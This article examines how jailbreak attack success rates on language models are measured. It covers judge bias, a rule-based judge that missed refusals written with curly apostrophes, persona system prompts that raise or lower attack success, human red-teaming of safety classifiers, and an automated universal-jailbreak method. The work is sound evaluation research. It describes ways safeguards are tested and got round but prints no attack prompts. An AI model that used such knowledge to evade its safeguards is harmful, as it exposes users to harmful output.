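Rando and colleagues point out that a judge can also be biased towards a defence that resembles it. Suppose an attack makes a chatbot produce 100 harmful answers, and the judge flags 80 of them. A developer then adds a filter built on the same model as the judge. The filter blocks those 80 answers and lets the other 20 through. The judge doesn't flag those 20, so the reported attack success rate is 0%, although users still receive 20 harmful answers. Any defence that rejects everything the judge would flag gets a perfect score by definition.

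Judges can also miss successful attacks. If a prompt gets the chatbot to write something harmful that the judge labels harmless, the tester records a failed attack. When a filter makes similar mistakes to the judge, the tester therefore overestimates the filter and underestimates attacks that get past both. Only labels from another source, in practice people, can reveal these errors.

### Seven models and two judges

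Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models and scored every answer twice. A set of rules counted an answer as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. A language model also classified each answer by its content as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

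| Model | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

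Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model under the rules, the second safest under the content judge, and the safest if only fully harmful answers count. Much of the difference arises because the rules recognised refusals only when they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 responses that the rules counted as successful attacks on it were refusals of this kind, and without them its attack success rate would be 21.2%.

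Xu and colleagues measure a judge's disagreement with people as the difference between the two overall success rates. This measure can mislead because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the seven-model study, the two judges' rates differ by only 2.1 points across all 1,750 answers (29.1% and 27.0%), even though the content judge's rate is 22.4 points higher on Mistral and 22.4 points lower on Llama 3.1.

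The content judge is not a reliable standard either. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. They also decided, after seeing the results, to count partly harmful answers. The judge was a version of Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, so it may share that model's blind spots.

The study also tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. Under the rules, the success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. Each model was tested on 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral is from 10 successes to 12, which could easily be chance. The fall on Llama 3.1, from 9 to 1, is harder to explain by chance, but some of the original 9 may have been refusals that the rules missed because they contained curly apostrophes.

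A protective reminder in the prompt did better in Niloy and Rahaman's tests, lowering attack success to 10% on Mistral and 5% on Llama 3.1. They used ready-made attack prompts and did not adapt them to the reminder. Similar reminders had no robustness left when Chen and colleagues tested them against an attacker who computed strings using a full copy of the defended system. Both results can be correct because they concern different attackers.

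### Changing the instructions around the attack

A success rate can also depend on settings that no one regards as part of the attack or the defence. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on seven open models in their default state, then reused the attack prompts after giving the models an ordinary system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Five system prompts asked for a personality, such as a conscientious one.

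One attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 2% of requests in the default state and 58% with a personality prompt. A personality prompt could also lower the success rate, as it did for a different attack on Llama 3.1, from 54% to 2%. Plain harmful requests failed in every state. The effect of a given personality also varied by model and attack, so developers cannot simply choose a safe personality.

Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. This count is weak evidence that the default is unusually safe. If the default and the five other states were equivalent, the default would have the highest rate in about one combination in six, so another state would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the shifts is better evidence. Someone who repeats a published test with another system prompt may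 get a very different figure, even with the same model, attack and judge.

### Human testers with a fixed protocol

Supporters of open-ended testing can reply that these faults apply to cheap automatic tests. A company can instead hire skilled people to attack the model, give them a fixed list of questions and a set time, and record how long they need. Anthropic tested its second generation of classifiers this way. In more than 1,700 hours, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's. The undefended model's answers give the judge a reference for each question, so the judge doesn't need a general definition of harm.

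Another team can repeat such a test, and a company can use it to compare systems if the testers, questions and time stay the same. It also gives more than a yes-or-no result. Anthropic reports how often testers found a weakness and the shortest time in which they found one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

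A test without a success still leaves a good deal open. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability is 5% when λ*T* is about 3. Over 1,700 hours, that is one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, so a system with that rate would still pass the test one time in twenty. Fifteen people working full time would reach 570 hours in about a week. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers and use similar methods.

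New attack methods are the larger problem. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human testing cannot show that a system will resist a program that searches in ways no tester tried.

The fixed questions also limit what the test can show, because a system that withholds eight answers about weapons may be weak on fraud or computer security, and a developer who knows the questions can prepare for them. Another limit is that the rule for success leaves out partial results. An attack that obtains seven of eight answers in full does not count as a universal jailbreak.

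People can also disagree about whether a finding counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the model's launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technique for misusing the model in cyberattacks counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. Under this rule, an output can stop counting as a serious success once other tools can produce it. For example, finding one flaw before its public disclosure would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it now would not, since scanners and existing models can find it too.

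### What a checkable claim has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a success criterion, a population of requests and the attacker's conditions. The evidence on repeated tries, judges, system prompts and one-sided bounds adds further items to that list. The table applies the full list to Niloy and Rahaman's claim that paraphrasing cut attack success on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 5%.

| Item | What the study states |
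|---|---|
| What counts as success | An answer of at least 50 characters without a listed refusal phrase |
| The judge's error rates for this model and attack | None; the rules are known to miss this model's refusals |
| Inputs the attacker may use | Any text in the threat model, but 20 fixed prompts in the test |
| What the attacker knows | Only the model's answers; the prompts were not adapted to the paraphraser |
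| Tries, and how they combine | One answer per prompt |
| Requests | Ten prompts with disguised text and ten with role-play |
| System and settings | Model version, randomness settings and date, but no random seed |
| Cost to ordinary users | None of ten harmless prompts blocked |
| Kind of bound | Results of attacks only, with no certificate |

Niloy and Rahaman disclose most of this and call the result provisional. The most serious mismatch is that their threat model lets the attacker write anything and revise it after each answer, but the test used prompts written in advance and sent once. The 5% therefore does not measure the attacker they describe.

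The samples are also small. One success in 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 25%. A defence that blocks none of ten harmless prompts in a test could still block a quarter of harmless prompts overall.

The evidence supports only a much narrower claim. In November 2026, a word-matching rule found no refusal in Llama 3.1's answers to 9 of 20 fixed prompts, and to 1 of the same 20 after the model had paraphrased them. Anyone can repeat that test with the published prompts and code, though the results may differ because it took one answer per prompt without a fixed seed. Testing whether paraphrasing protects the model from an attacker who adapts would require letting the attacker see the paraphraser's effect and try again.
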